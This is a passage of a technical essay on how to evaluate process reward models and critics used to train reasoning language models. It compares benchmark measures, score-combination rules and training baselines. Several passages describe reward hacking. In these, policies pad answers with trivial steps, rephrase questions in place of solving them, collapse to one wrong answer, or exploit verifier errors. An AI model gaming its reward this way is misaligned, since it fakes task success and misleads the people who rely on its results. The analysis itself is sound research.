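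In an unweighted average over several benchmarks, the smallest ones contribute most of the noise. The Qwen team's seven benchmarks range from 272 problems in Minerva Math to 5,000 in MATH. If q is 10% on each, the standard error of a difference in the average is about 0.4 points, so the 0.6-point advantage of Monte Carlo labels over the judge's labels on the same solutions is within the range of chance. The 1.0-point advantage over human labels is just outside that range, but this doesn't account for the variation from retraining each PRM. Minerva Math alone contributes almost half of the 1.6-point spread in the table, through a difference of 14 problems.

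Best-of-8 barely distinguishes PRMs that differ enormously in their ability to locate errors. The claim that the two measures rank the training sets in opposite orders is weaker than this finding, and weaker than it first appears.

### Right answers with wrong steps

Zhang and colleagues argue that PRMs get inflated best-of-N scores by accepting flawed solutions that end in the right answer. To test this, they took the 521 ProcessBench solutions of this kind and checked how often each PRM located the first wrong step. They average the four subsets equally, which gives the seven GSM8K solutions a quarter of the weight. Skywork-PRM-7B scores 27.8% by that method, mostly because it got four of those seven right. Pooling all 521 solutions gives these rates:

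| Verifier | Best-of-8 (%) | Errors located in flawed solutions with right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2 | 14 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 64.9 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 66 |

Between the first and third rows, the detection rate more than doubles while best-of-8 accuracy rises by 0.7 points. The PRMs probably accept fewer flawed solutions than these detection rates suggest, because flagging a neighbouring step doesn't count as a detection here but would still give the whole answer a low score.

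The Qwen team also checked which step each PRM scored lowest. When step scores are combined by taking their product or minimum, a single very low score can decide an answer's rank. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of answers. The final step usually states the result, so these PRMs often rank answers by their results rather than by their reasoning. The proportion was much lower for the team's own two PRMs.

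Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern in their data to developers optimising PRMs for best-of-N, but the data don't establish the cause. An accurate value model would also give many wrong answers their lowest score at the step that states the result, because the chance of success is lowest there. Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels and EurusPRM's training on final outcomes could each produce the pattern without anyone tuning for best-of-N.

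### Combining the step scores

A best-of-N result also depends on the rule that turns step scores into an answer score. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier steps are, the product of the scores is the probability that every step is correct. But a state value already includes the risk of later errors, so multiplying state values counts the same risks repeatedly.

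Suppose a value model scores two answers to the same problem. The right one takes an unusual route that looks unpromising at first, and the wrong one starts well and slips at the end:

| Answer | Scores after steps 1, 2 and 3 | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.30, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Wrong | 0.90, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Ranking the answers by their last score selects the right one, but ranking them by the product or the minimum of their step scores selects the wrong one. Both methods penalise the right answer for its early risk, which no longer matters once the answer is complete.

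Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last score for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the product or minimum for those trained on human or judge labels. Their best-of-8 results support this only in part:

| PRM | Labels | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
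| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Monte Carlo | 64.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and judge | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 |

Using the last step's score helped the first PRM but not the other two trained on Monte Carlo labels alone. When the larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote the answers, even the first PRM did slightly better with the product of the step scores.

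The rule for combining step scores can also change which PRM ranks higher. The PRM trained on PRM800K is 0.6 points ahead of the one that the team trained on Math-Shepherd data when the rule is to take the product, but 0.7 points behind when the rule is to take the last score. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance, but papers often rank PRMs on gaps of this size.

The best-of-N accuracy of a prompted judge also depends on how it is asked to evaluate answers. When QwQ-32B-Preview marked each step right or wrong and the team kept the answer with the highest share of steps marked right, best-of-8 accuracy was 65.3%. When the same model compared answers two at a time in a knockout tournament, accuracy was 67.6%. Changing the question format therefore raised accuracy by 2.3 points, which is more than the spread between the four training sets.

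### Whose answers does the verifier rank?

A verifier can beat majority voting with one policy and lose to it with another. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 1.4 points above majority voting over eight answers when Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote the answers, and 0.3 points below it when Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small PRM has difficulty supervising a much larger policy.

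Results on the individual benchmarks suggest a narrower explanation. With the larger policy, the PRM scored 8.5 points below majority voting on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, but averaged about one point above it on the other six benchmarks. Faulty reasoning can more easily end on the right answer when a question is multiple-choice, so a verifier that penalises faulty reasoning would reject more right answers on MMLU STEM. The PRM may also be weaker outside mathematics.

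*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) shows a larger reversal. It tested a PRM, trained on part of PRM800K, on answers from six policies to 500 competition problems, averaging accuracy over N from 8 to 128. For answers from LLaMA3 70B, the PRM raised accuracy from 43.6% with a single answer to 57.2%. For answers from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, it lowered accuracy from 51.6% to 46.0%, so choosing an answer at random would have been better.

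One possible reason is a mismatch between the labels and the scoring rule. The paper used the final step's score as the answer's score, but PRM800K's annotators mostly stopped labeling at the first wrong step. Their labels therefore include few examples of how to score the last step of an answer that went wrong much earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, since the same rule worked well with the other policies. Reasoning models also write longer answers that return to earlier mistakes, which PRM800K's solutions rarely do.

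### What happens as N grows

A larger N gives the verifier more right answers to find and more wrong answers that might deceive it. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are right and score 0.8, 89% are wrong and score 0.3, and the other 1% are wrong but so persuasive that they score 0.95. The verifier succeeds if the sample contains a right answer and no persuasive wrong one:

$$\text{accuracy}(N) = 0.99^N - 0.89^N$$

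Best-of-N accuracy is 10% with one answer, 53% with eight and 73% with 23. It then falls to 53% with 64 answers and 28% with 128, although pass@N is almost 100% by then. This decline, which a test at N = 8 would not reveal, is called over-optimisation. It happens because searching harder for high scores eventually turns up wrong answers that the verifier scores too highly, instead of better answers.

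Some published results show verifiers that fail to benefit from a larger N. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) compared several PRMs on the same 500 competition problems. With Mistral-7B-Instruct as the policy, the best-of-N accuracies were:

| Method | N = 8 | N = 32 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 18.2 | 21.0 | 22.8 |
| ImplicitPRM | 19.0 | 18.4 | 17.6 |
| Monte Carlo labels | 24.6 | 30.0 | 33.2 |

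ImplicitPRM learns step scores from final outcomes alone. Its accuracy fell by 1.4 points, which is only seven problems and could be chance. But it gained nothing from eight times as many answers, while the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gained 8.6 points. The gap between them grew from 5.6 points to 15.6, so comparing them at one value of N does little to predict how they compare at another. The result also depends on the policy, because ImplicitPRM did improve with N on answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

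A control experiment by Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* shows a clearer decline. They trained a PRM on labels that were random for every step after the first, and its best-of-N accuracy fell as N grew. If its scores had been unrelated to correctness, accuracy would have stayed flat, because choosing at random gives the same accuracy on average for any N. The decline therefore means the PRM tended to score wrong answers higher than correct ones. It tended to do the same with steps: on ProcessBench solutions, its AUC for telling correct steps from wrong ones was 0.379.

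Both cases involve weak verifiers, and neither shows at what N accuracy would start to fall with a good one. The averages over N from 8 to 128 in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* can't show this either, because an average hides the peak and any fall after it.

The Qwen team also ran best-of-64, but those results can't safely be compared with its best-of-8 results. On Minerva Math, majority voting falls from 41.2% with 8 answers to 34.6% with 64 from the same policy, which suggests that the sampling or grading changed. The best-of-64 average also gives a lot of weight to very small tests. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is 0.2 points below majority voting overall because it got four fewer problems right out of the 40 in AMC23, an American school competition.

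### When the two measures agree

Best-of-N accuracy is the right measure when the verifier will be used to choose one answer from several, because the user only needs the final answer to be correct. The test needs to use the same policy, problems and N as the intended application. The verifier also needs to beat majority voting, which takes almost no extra compute once the answers have been generated.

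Best-of-N and step-level tests also often rank the same PRMs highest. Among the PRMs of 7 to 8 billion parameters that the Qwen team compared, its own Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored highest on both measures, with 67.6% on best-of-8 and 73.5 on ProcessBench. Both scores also fell when the team required more of the eight Monte Carlo continuations to succeed for a step to count as correct.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) introduce *SCAN*, a method that trains PRMs on Monte Carlo labels while correcting for noise in those labels. They also tested twelve PRMs on best-of-8, using the same set of answers for each to remove differences in sampling. Across the eleven PRMs that also have a ProcessBench score, the rank correlation between best-of-8 accuracy and ProcessBench score is about 0.83.

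However, the twelve PRMs' best-of-8 accuracies range only from 68.3% to 70.1%, while their ProcessBench scores range from 26.6 to 74.3. For example, RLHFlow-PRM-DeepSeek-8B and the SCAN model trained on the smaller of two datasets are 0.1 points apart on best-of-8 but 30.2 points apart on ProcessBench.

The two rankings plausibly agree because PRMs from different developers vary in overall quality, and a stronger base model and cleaner data help on both measures. The rankings should diverge more when PRMs have the same base model and differ mainly in their training labels, as in the Qwen team's comparison of four training sets.

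### Results from 2026

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* comes close to that situation. It trained six PRMs from one base model on solutions from the Math-Shepherd data, using different ways of deciding which steps deserve credit for the outcome. LCA, the paper's own method, learns from final answers on the assumption that an answer is only as good as its worst step. The best-of-N figures average three policies and three values of N, and majority voting scores 50.2% on the same average:

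| Training method | ProcessBench | Best-of-N (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LCA | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| ImplicitPRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 27.8 | 53.8 |

LCA leads on both measures, but the two methods with the lowest ProcessBench scores come second and third on best-of-N. The rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.14 across all six methods and −0.5 without LCA. Six methods are too few to estimate a correlation well, but these results don't support using one measure in place of the other.

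Lee and colleagues give an example in which best-of-N fails to notice a broken step verifier. They label a step by how much it raises a language model's probability of the right answer, minus how much it raises the probability of plausible wrong answers. They also trained PRMs on each half of this label separately:

| Label | AUC for steps | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 on 500 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
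| Right-answer half only | 0.419 | 15.5 | 41.6 |
| Wrong-answer half only | 0.725 | 24.7 | 40.8 |
| Both halves | 0.765 | 39.5 | 50.4 |

The PRM in the first row ranks wrong steps above correct ones more often than not, yet its best-of-8 score differs from that of the PRM in the second row by only four problems. Best-of-8 did identify the full method as the best, by a margin too large to be due to chance.

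*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* tests the two sources of training labels separately and together. Its method, RSP, estimates at each step the probability that correct reasoning goes wrong and the probability that incorrect reasoning recovers. With only human step labels, RSP scored 58.3 on ProcessBench and 72.0% on best-of-N. With only final outcomes, it scored 56.2 and 74.2%. As in the Qwen team's result, step labels helped more with finding errors and outcome labels with choosing answers, though the differences here were smaller, at about two points each. Training on both gave 65.8 and 74.4%. Adding human labels to outcome labels thus raised the ProcessBench score by 9.6 points but best-of-N accuracy by only 0.2, and a developer who looked only at best-of-N might have decided that the human labels weren't worth collecting.

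### Does beam search give a better test?

Beam search requires the verifier to judge unfinished answers, which best-of-N never does. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses a version that keeps four partial answers. The policy writes 4, 8 or 12 possible next steps for each, the verifier scores all 16, 32 or 48 results, and the search keeps the best four and repeats. A bad early choice can discard every promising partial answer, and the verifier can't recover them later.

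With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy, and verifiers built on Qwen3-4B, the accuracies on the 500 competition problems were:

| Verifier's training labels | 4 next steps | 8 next steps | 12 next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | 62.3 | 59.8 | 61.4 |
| Final outcomes | 73.1 | 75.2 | 74.9 |
| Both, with RSP | 76.0 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

When the verifiers guide a search, the one trained on final outcomes leads the one trained on human labels by 11 to 15 points, compared with an average of 4.8 points across six policies in the best-of-N test. The policy used in the search gets 65.8% with a single unguided answer in the best-of-N test. If the sampling settings were the same, searching with the verifier trained on human labels was less accurate than taking that single answer.

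Beam search is therefore more sensitive than best-of-N, but it doesn't test whether a verifier finds errors. When trained only on final outcomes, RSP scored 9.8 points higher in beam search than when trained only on step labels, but 2.1 points lower on ProcessBench. Beam search succeeds if its final answer is right, so a verifier that predicts state value can do well even if it keeps a false step, such as the count of 40 pairs.

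Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their own search experiment, in which the PRM chose the best of eight candidate steps at each point. They note that the step most likely to be correct may not lead to the right answer, and that a value model would suit the task better. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 63.5% and Skywork-PRM-7B reached 62.2%, although the two are 31.4 points apart on ProcessBench. Majority voting over eight complete answers reached 62.5%.

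Beam search also makes it harder to run a controlled comparison of verifiers. In best-of-N, every verifier can score the same stored answers, but in beam search each verifier's scores determine which partial answers the policy continues. Two verifiers are therefore soon scoring different text, and testing a new one means generating all the answers again.

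## If the trained policy improves, was the value model good?

Many papers judge a critic or verifier by the policy trained with it, because developers usually want a better policy. What we can infer about the critic or verifier from an improved policy depends on how training used it. A policy can still learn when the critic used as its baseline is useless. Using a verifier as the reward changes the policy's training objective, so the result also depends on whether the policy learned to exploit the verifier's errors.

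### Why a useless baseline doesn't stop learning

With λ = 1, the policy update multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by G − b(s), where b(s) is the critic's prediction. The prediction contributes nothing to the average update:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\bigr] = b(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

$$= b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

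The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the same derivation. The expected update is therefore the same whether the critic is perfect, outputs a constant or outputs random numbers. Given enough answers, the policy can improve with any of them. In PPO the expected updates are only approximately equal, because normalisation and clipping depend on the advantages in the batch.

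The proof requires that the prediction contain no information about the token or anything that follows from it. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) states this condition for critics that receive extra information. A critic that could see the final result of the answer it was scoring would predict every return exactly and have an EV of 1, but every advantage would be zero, so the policy would learn nothing. The critic in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* faces this problem because it is a small network that reads the policy's internal states from finished answers. The method avoids the problem by predicting each answer's value from the internal states of a different answer.

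The proof also fails when some answers are left out of the policy update. Zhou and colleagues, who developed EasyPPO, studied training that drops answers cut off at the length limit. Let C be the event that an answer finishes. If only finished answers count, the baseline b contributes −b∇P(C) to the expected gradient instead of zero, so the value model's prediction affects how strongly the policy learns to finish.

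If the critic also trains only on finished answers, it learns their average return, which cancels the incentive to finish. A policy that finishes half its answers and gets 80% of those right succeeds 40% of the time. If it finishes only a tenth and gets 90% of those right, it succeeds 9% of the time, but this counts as an improvement under the filtered training. On programming problems, Zhou and colleagues saw the reward on finished answers rise while the share of unfinished answers approached 100%. Training the critic on all answers restored the incentive to finish.

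### The most a better baseline can offer

At λ = 1, the advantage is G − V̂, so an EV of 0.64 means the advantages have 36% of the variance of the returns. If the variance of the policy gradient estimate falls in proportion, 1,000 answers with this critic give about as precise an estimate as 2,800 with a constant baseline. This is a rough guide, because the variance also depends on the gradients of the individual tokens.

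The gain is smaller if training already uses a group mean as the baseline. In the earlier batch of prompts with success rates of 90% and 10%, the EV of 0.64 came entirely from differences between prompts. With eight answers per prompt, subtracting the mean reward of the other seven from each answer's reward gives advantages with a variance of 0.103. Subtracting the prompt's exact success rate instead would lower the variance to 0.09, a reduction of one eighth.

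A larger group doesn't help much either. Venkatraman and colleagues calculate that, at a success rate of 50%, going from 8 to 16 answers lowers the standard error of the group mean from 0.19 to 0.13. But it halves the number of different prompts in a batch of the same size.

A critic can improve on the group mean by tracking changes within an answer. In the earlier example of a single prompt with a 50% success rate, an accurate critic explained 64% of the variance by the middle of the answer, while the group mean explained none.

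A baseline also can't correct a faulty reward. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) argue in *VRPO* that a strong value model is essential when rewards are noisy, and their method outperformed PPO and GRPO on dialogue, mathematics and science questions. At λ = 1, a better baseline can reduce the effect of random noise, but if the reward consistently favours a certain kind of wrong answer, the expected update still favours it.

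### Le Critique: changing only what the critic sees

Venkatraman and colleagues compared ordinary critics with critics that receive information hidden from the policy, which they call privileged value functions. They used λ = 1 and the same training settings for both. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the extra information depended on the task:

| Task | What the policy does | What the privileged critic also sees |
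|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | Solves generated reasoning problems | The right answer |
| CodeIO | Predicts a program's output or a possible input | Three other answers to the same prompt and their rewards |
| Sudoku | Fills in one cell per turn | The completed grid |

They ran Reasoning Gym twice, once with one answer per prompt and once with eight. In all four settings, the privileged critic had a higher EV and the policy trained with it reached a higher reward. This is strong evidence that a better critic can improve the policy, because the critic's input was the only difference between the runs being compared. At λ = 1, that input could help the policy only by making its updates less noisy.

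The evidence that a larger gain in EV produces a larger gain in reward is weaker. Both gains were smallest on Reasoning Gym with eight answers per prompt and largest on Sudoku. But this is a correlation across four settings, with two or three runs per method, and the settings also differ in task, group size and the kind of extra information. Venkatraman and colleagues also measured EV over the last 50 batches of each run, on answers from that run's own policy, so the better policy could have caused some of the difference in EV.

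The Sudoku results also show that a critic's accuracy late in training can hide earlier damage. The ordinary critic led to a worse policy there than the group mean did. Venkatraman and colleagues then tested TETHER, a baseline that mixes the two:

$$b = (1-\rho)\,\bar G_{\text{others}} + \rho\,\hat V(s)$$

Here Ḡ_others is the mean return of the other answers to the same prompt. TETHER starts with ρ = 0 and after each batch moves it towards the value that would have best predicted that batch's returns. It uses the new ρ only on the next batch, since using a ρ fitted to the current batch's returns on that same batch would break the condition for an unbiased baseline.

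On Sudoku, ρ settled higher than on any other task, so the critic eventually became useful for predicting returns. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that relying on it before then slowed the policy's early learning, and that the effect compounded. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks in its own comparison, but still did worse than the group mean on Sudoku.

### CARL: a critic that assigns the credit

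A critic has more influence when λ is below 1. *Knowing When to Ask* presents CARL, a method that trains Qwen2.5 models to decide when to search for information or run a calculation. CARL divides each attempt into segments, such as writing a query, extracting facts from the result and giving the final answer. A segment's advantage is the critic's prediction at the end of the segment minus its prediction at the start. For the last segment, the actual reward replaces the end prediction. This is the same as setting λ = 0 and treating each segment as one action, so the critic's errors can bias the update.

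The critic's EV on held-out attempts rose from 0.52 to 0.79 during training with the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.48 to 0.76 with the 3-billion-parameter model. CARL overtook Search-R1, a PPO method, at around step 100 with the larger model and step 150 with the smaller one, in both cases when EV reached 0.60. The paper concludes that segment-level credit becomes reliable enough to outperform PPO when EV is about 0.60.

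That conclusion rests on a correlation at two model sizes. EV and accuracy both rise during training, so they would pass any two chosen levels at some point. The paper measured EV only every 50 steps, so the true crossing could have come well before the step reported. The two methods also handle search results differently, so when one overtakes the other depends on more than the critic. There is little reason to expect the 0.60 threshold to hold on other tasks.

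#### The warm-up experiment

The paper also changed how it trained the critic before reinforcement learning began. The full warm-up used a selected mix of attempts with and without tools, on questions the model could and couldn't answer unaided. Another version used randomly chosen attempts, and a third skipped the warm-up. These are the results for the larger model, with accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two sources:

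| Warm-up | AUC | ECE | Brier score | CARL accuracy (%) | PPO accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected attempts | 0.93 | 0.043 | 0.179 | 47.9 | 42.8 |
| Random attempts | 0.72 | 0.137 | 0.266 | 43.8 | 40.5 |
| None | 0.54 | 0.238 | 0.328 | 39.2 | 37.5 |

The AUC, ECE and Brier score describe CARL's critic when it sees only the question. The AUC measures how well the critic's predictions separate questions that the untrained model can answer without tools from those it can't. It doesn't measure how well the predictions separate successful attempts from failed ones.

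About half the attempts succeeded, so a constant prediction of 0.5 would have a Brier score of about 0.25. The Brier skill scores are therefore about 0.28, −0.06 and −0.31, so only the critic with the full warm-up predicted better than a constant. Its EV after warm-up was higher, at 0.52, probably because EV also covers later points in the attempt, when the result is easier to predict.

The paper attributes the high ECE without warm-up to the critic predicting about 0.5 for every question. But its calibration table shows predictions spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, with a success rate near 50% at every level. Random numbers would give this pattern and a Brier score of about 0.33. With λ = 0, that randomness goes directly into the advantages.

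Changing the warm-up is an intervention, so it gives better evidence than the EV crossover. The larger model had only one run for each of the two weaker warm-ups, but the smaller model had three runs for every version. The smaller model's average accuracy over five benchmarks was 48.0% after a warm-up on selected attempts, 43.6% after one on random attempts and 39.8% with no warm-up.

However, the intervention changed more than the critic, because CARL's critic and policy share most of their network and the warm-up trains the shared part too. According to the paper, an untrained critic's gradients damage the shared network, and the policy then has to recover. Some of the lost accuracy could come from this damage rather than from bad advantages.

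A separate check compared CARL's critic with human labels, without using the policy's accuracy. An annotator examined 300 pairs of a query and the extraction that followed. When the model extracted the fact it needed, the critic's prediction rose in 139 of 175 cases. When the search had found the fact but the model left it out, the prediction fell in 62 of 86 cases. Across both groups, the prediction usually moved in the right direction, but it moved the wrong way in more than a fifth of cases.

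### Inaccurate critics in robot control

Researchers had seen policies improve with inaccurate critics before they applied PPO to language-model reasoning. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) examined PPO and a related method on simulated robots that learn to walk or hop. The critic predicted its training targets well, even for states it hadn't trained on. But those targets were partly based on the critic's own earlier predictions, and on the walking task its values were off by about 50%.

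To test how much this mattered, they compared the critic with a far more accurate value function fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy. The accurate values reduced the variance of the policy's gradient much more than the critic did. With the roughly 2,000 pairs used in a normal update, the critic's reduction looked small. Yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

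A critic can therefore be far from the true values and still make a large difference to the policy. This result may not carry over to language models, where the usual alternative to a critic is a group mean rather than no baseline. Robot-control rewards also arrive throughout an episode, so subtracting even a rough estimate of the total reward can remove a lot of variance.

Better critics helped on such tasks too. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) searched among slightly altered copies of the critic for one that predicted better. The resulting policies learned from fewer samples and earned higher returns.

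### When the verifier supplies the reward

Suppose training adds a verifier's score v_t to the reward at every step. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[G + \alpha\sum_t v_t\Bigr],$$

where α sets the weight of the scores. A three-step solution with scores of 0.9 collects 2.7 points from the verifier, and a ten-step solution with the same scores collects 9. The policy can therefore gain by adding obvious but true statements. Even a verifier that judged every step correctly could make the policy worse in this way.

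Rewards based on agreement can fail differently. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that treats the most common of 16 final answers as correct. At first, the policy did about as well as one trained with a reward based on the true answers. After 150 steps, training collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

#### Potential-based shaping

There is a way to add step rewards without changing the objective. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 as potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ of the text so far, called the potential, and set it to zero once the answer ends. With γ = 1, the extra reward for a step is the change in potential:

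$$F_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

When the extra rewards are summed from step t to the end, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving −Φ(s_t). The return from that step becomes G − Φ(s_t), which is the original return minus a baseline. By the earlier proof, the expected update stays the same however wrong the potential is.

For example, the failed three-step answer from the first section had predicted values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. Using them as the potential gives extra rewards of +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, which add up to −0.5. This total depends only on the prediction at the prompt, so padding the answer with extra steps doesn't change it.

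Using the verifier's scores directly as rewards loses this protection, as does leaving a nonzero potential at the end. Basing rewards on changes in potential isn't enough to keep it either. CARL's intermediate advantages have this form, but CARL credits each segment only with its own change instead of the total up to the end, so a wrong prediction can still send credit to the wrong segment. *Knowing When to Ask* also notes that its critic keeps changing during training, while the full guarantee requires a stable potential.

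### Rewarding progress under another policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, give a reason why an accurate critic of the current policy may be the wrong source of step rewards. They reward a step for progress, meaning how much it raises the chance of success, but they measure that chance for a separate policy, the prover. In their update, the reward for a step a is

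$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a),$$

where Q^π is the trained policy's chance of success after the step and A^μ is the change in the prover's chance.

If the prover is the policy itself, the progress term only repeats the training signal from the outcome reward, so even perfect predictions would add no new information. A prover strong enough to solve the problem from any step doesn't help either, nor does one so weak that it always fails, because their chances of success hardly change from one step to the next.

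For example, suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success from 5% to 15%. The prover makes K attempts with this policy and succeeds if any of them does, so its chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K:

| Attempts by the prover | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

The prover with four attempts separates the step from its alternatives most clearly. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's improvement. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more between possible steps, and falls if the prover and the policy strongly disagree about which steps are good.

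In their experiments, verifiers trained to predict a prover's progress raised the accuracy of 2- and 9-billion-parameter policies by more than 6 percentage points compared with training on outcome rewards alone. The policies also needed five to six times fewer samples. Of the two provers they tried, the 2-billion-parameter one worked better for both policies. The policies overtook their provers within a few updates, but the step rewards kept helping.

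A model that predicts the weaker prover's success would usually underestimate the stronger policy's chance of success. It can still be the better source of rewards, so the policy's improvement doesn't show that the model predicts the policy's state values accurately. The improvement also doesn't show that the model finds errors, because Setlur and colleagues don't aim to reward sound steps. They argue that a policy may need trivial or even incorrect steps on the way to a right answer.

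Another experiment used a strong prover's chance of success as the reward, instead of the change in that chance. The policy learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. A strong prover can usually succeed from a rephrased question, so rephrasing gets a high score without making progress, even if every score is accurate.

### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

To answer this for PRMs, researchers would need to train the same policy with many PRMs and compare the gains with the PRMs' scores on ProcessBench or PRMBench. There is little evidence on the question. Zhang and colleagues, who trained the Qwen PRMs, acknowledged in 2025 that the best way to use PRMs in reinforcement learning remained unexplored. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that a PRM with high accuracy on a fixed test set may fail when a policy explores unfamiliar text, and it calls for tests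 on the policy's own answers.

The closest comparisons use general reward models, which score whole answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its benchmark strongly predict best-of-N performance. For training, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family, which a benchmark that tests the reward model alone can't capture. *RewardBench 2* also cites a 2025 finding by Razin and colleagues that training results depend not only on a reward model's accuracy but also on how much its scores vary between answers to the same prompt. This resembles the requirement that a prover distinguish between possible steps.

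*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) uses a design that could also work for PRMs. It trains policies with different reward models and measures the increase in a separate reward that it treats as ground truth. It then compares this increase, averaged over three runs, with several measures of each reward model's accuracy. One measure uses prompts from the training set and another uses RewardBench 2, so the design can show whether the choice of test examples matters.

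*ScalePRM* compares verifiers directly as rewards, though it doesn't relate the results to an error-detection benchmark. Average accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of AIME was:

| Source of the reward | Policy accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Verifier that reasons about each step before judging it | 41.1 |
| Check against the true final answer | 38.0 |
| Verifier that judges each step directly | 34.0 |
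| Verifier that judges only the outcome | 33.5 |

The answer check uses the true answers, so the best verifier can't have beaten it by judging final answers more accurately. Judging the steps may have given the policy useful extra information. But the lead over the answer check is equivalent to only about three AIME problems, since each year's AIME has 30 problems and one problem moves the average by 1.1 points if the three tests count equally. The 7-point lead over direct step judgement is more convincing, and it suggests that reasoning before the verdict makes a verifier more useful as a reward.

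### Other reasons one policy may beat another

Training runs of the same method can end very differently. Zhou and colleagues repeated their experiment on programming problems three times with EasyPPO and three times with the strongest alternative. None of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two of the alternative's three did. With only one run of each, the alternative could have looked stable or collapsed. Their main comparison uses one run per method and takes each method's best checkpoint. In that comparison, EasyPPO's gain over PPO on AIME is 1.46 points, less than half of what solving one more problem on every attempt would add.

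Many new methods also change more than the critic. Liu and colleagues average the predictions of two small critics, but they also skip policy updates on the tokens where the critics agree most. In one test that reused each batch heavily, leaving out a fifth of the tokens improved accuracy by about 6 points. We therefore can't judge the critics by the full method's lead over PPO. Their comparison of two ways to train the paired critics is more informative because it keeps the rest of the method the same.

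λ can matter as much as the critic. When *Knowing When to Ask* varied λ on the smaller model and kept the warm-up and segments the same, average accuracy was 48.0% at λ = 0, 48.1% at 0.1, 44.8% at 0.5 and 40.9% at 1. Moving from 0 to 1 cost 7.1 points, close to the 8.2 points lost by skipping the warm-up. Even tiny changes can have an effect. On Reasoning Gym, Venkatraman and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.999888, which still passes about 40% of the final signal back over 8,192 tokens. Rewards improved with both ordinary and privileged critics.

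Differences in computation and tuning can also favour one method. Venkatraman and colleagues gave their critics and the group mean the same number of answers, but the critics needed additional processors. This doesn't affect their comparison of the two kinds of critic, which used the same resources. Learning rates chosen for one method may make another perform worse.

A critic can also score better as the policy improves because the policy has become easier to predict. This may be why SP³O's policy gains came with better critic scores, since each critic was tested on answers from its own policy.

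### A fair test of a critic

A fair test would give every critic the same stored answers from one saved policy. Researchers could then use each critic to calculate the policy's gradient from many small batches and measure how closely each result matches the gradient from a very large batch, as Ilyas and colleagues did. At λ = 1, this directly measures what a baseline is supposed to improve, and it doesn't require training a policy for each critic.

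To test the effect on learning, they would start several training runs from the same policy. The prompts, number of answers, λ, learning rate and clipping rule would stay the same, and only the source of the predictions would change:

| Source of the predictions | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Many fresh continuations from each position | Roughly the most that accurate values can offer |
| The critic being tested | The result of interest |
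| The critic's average prediction for the prompt's other answers at the same position | What the critic offers without judging the particular answer |
| Predictions shuffled between prompts | What happens when the critic's information is lost |

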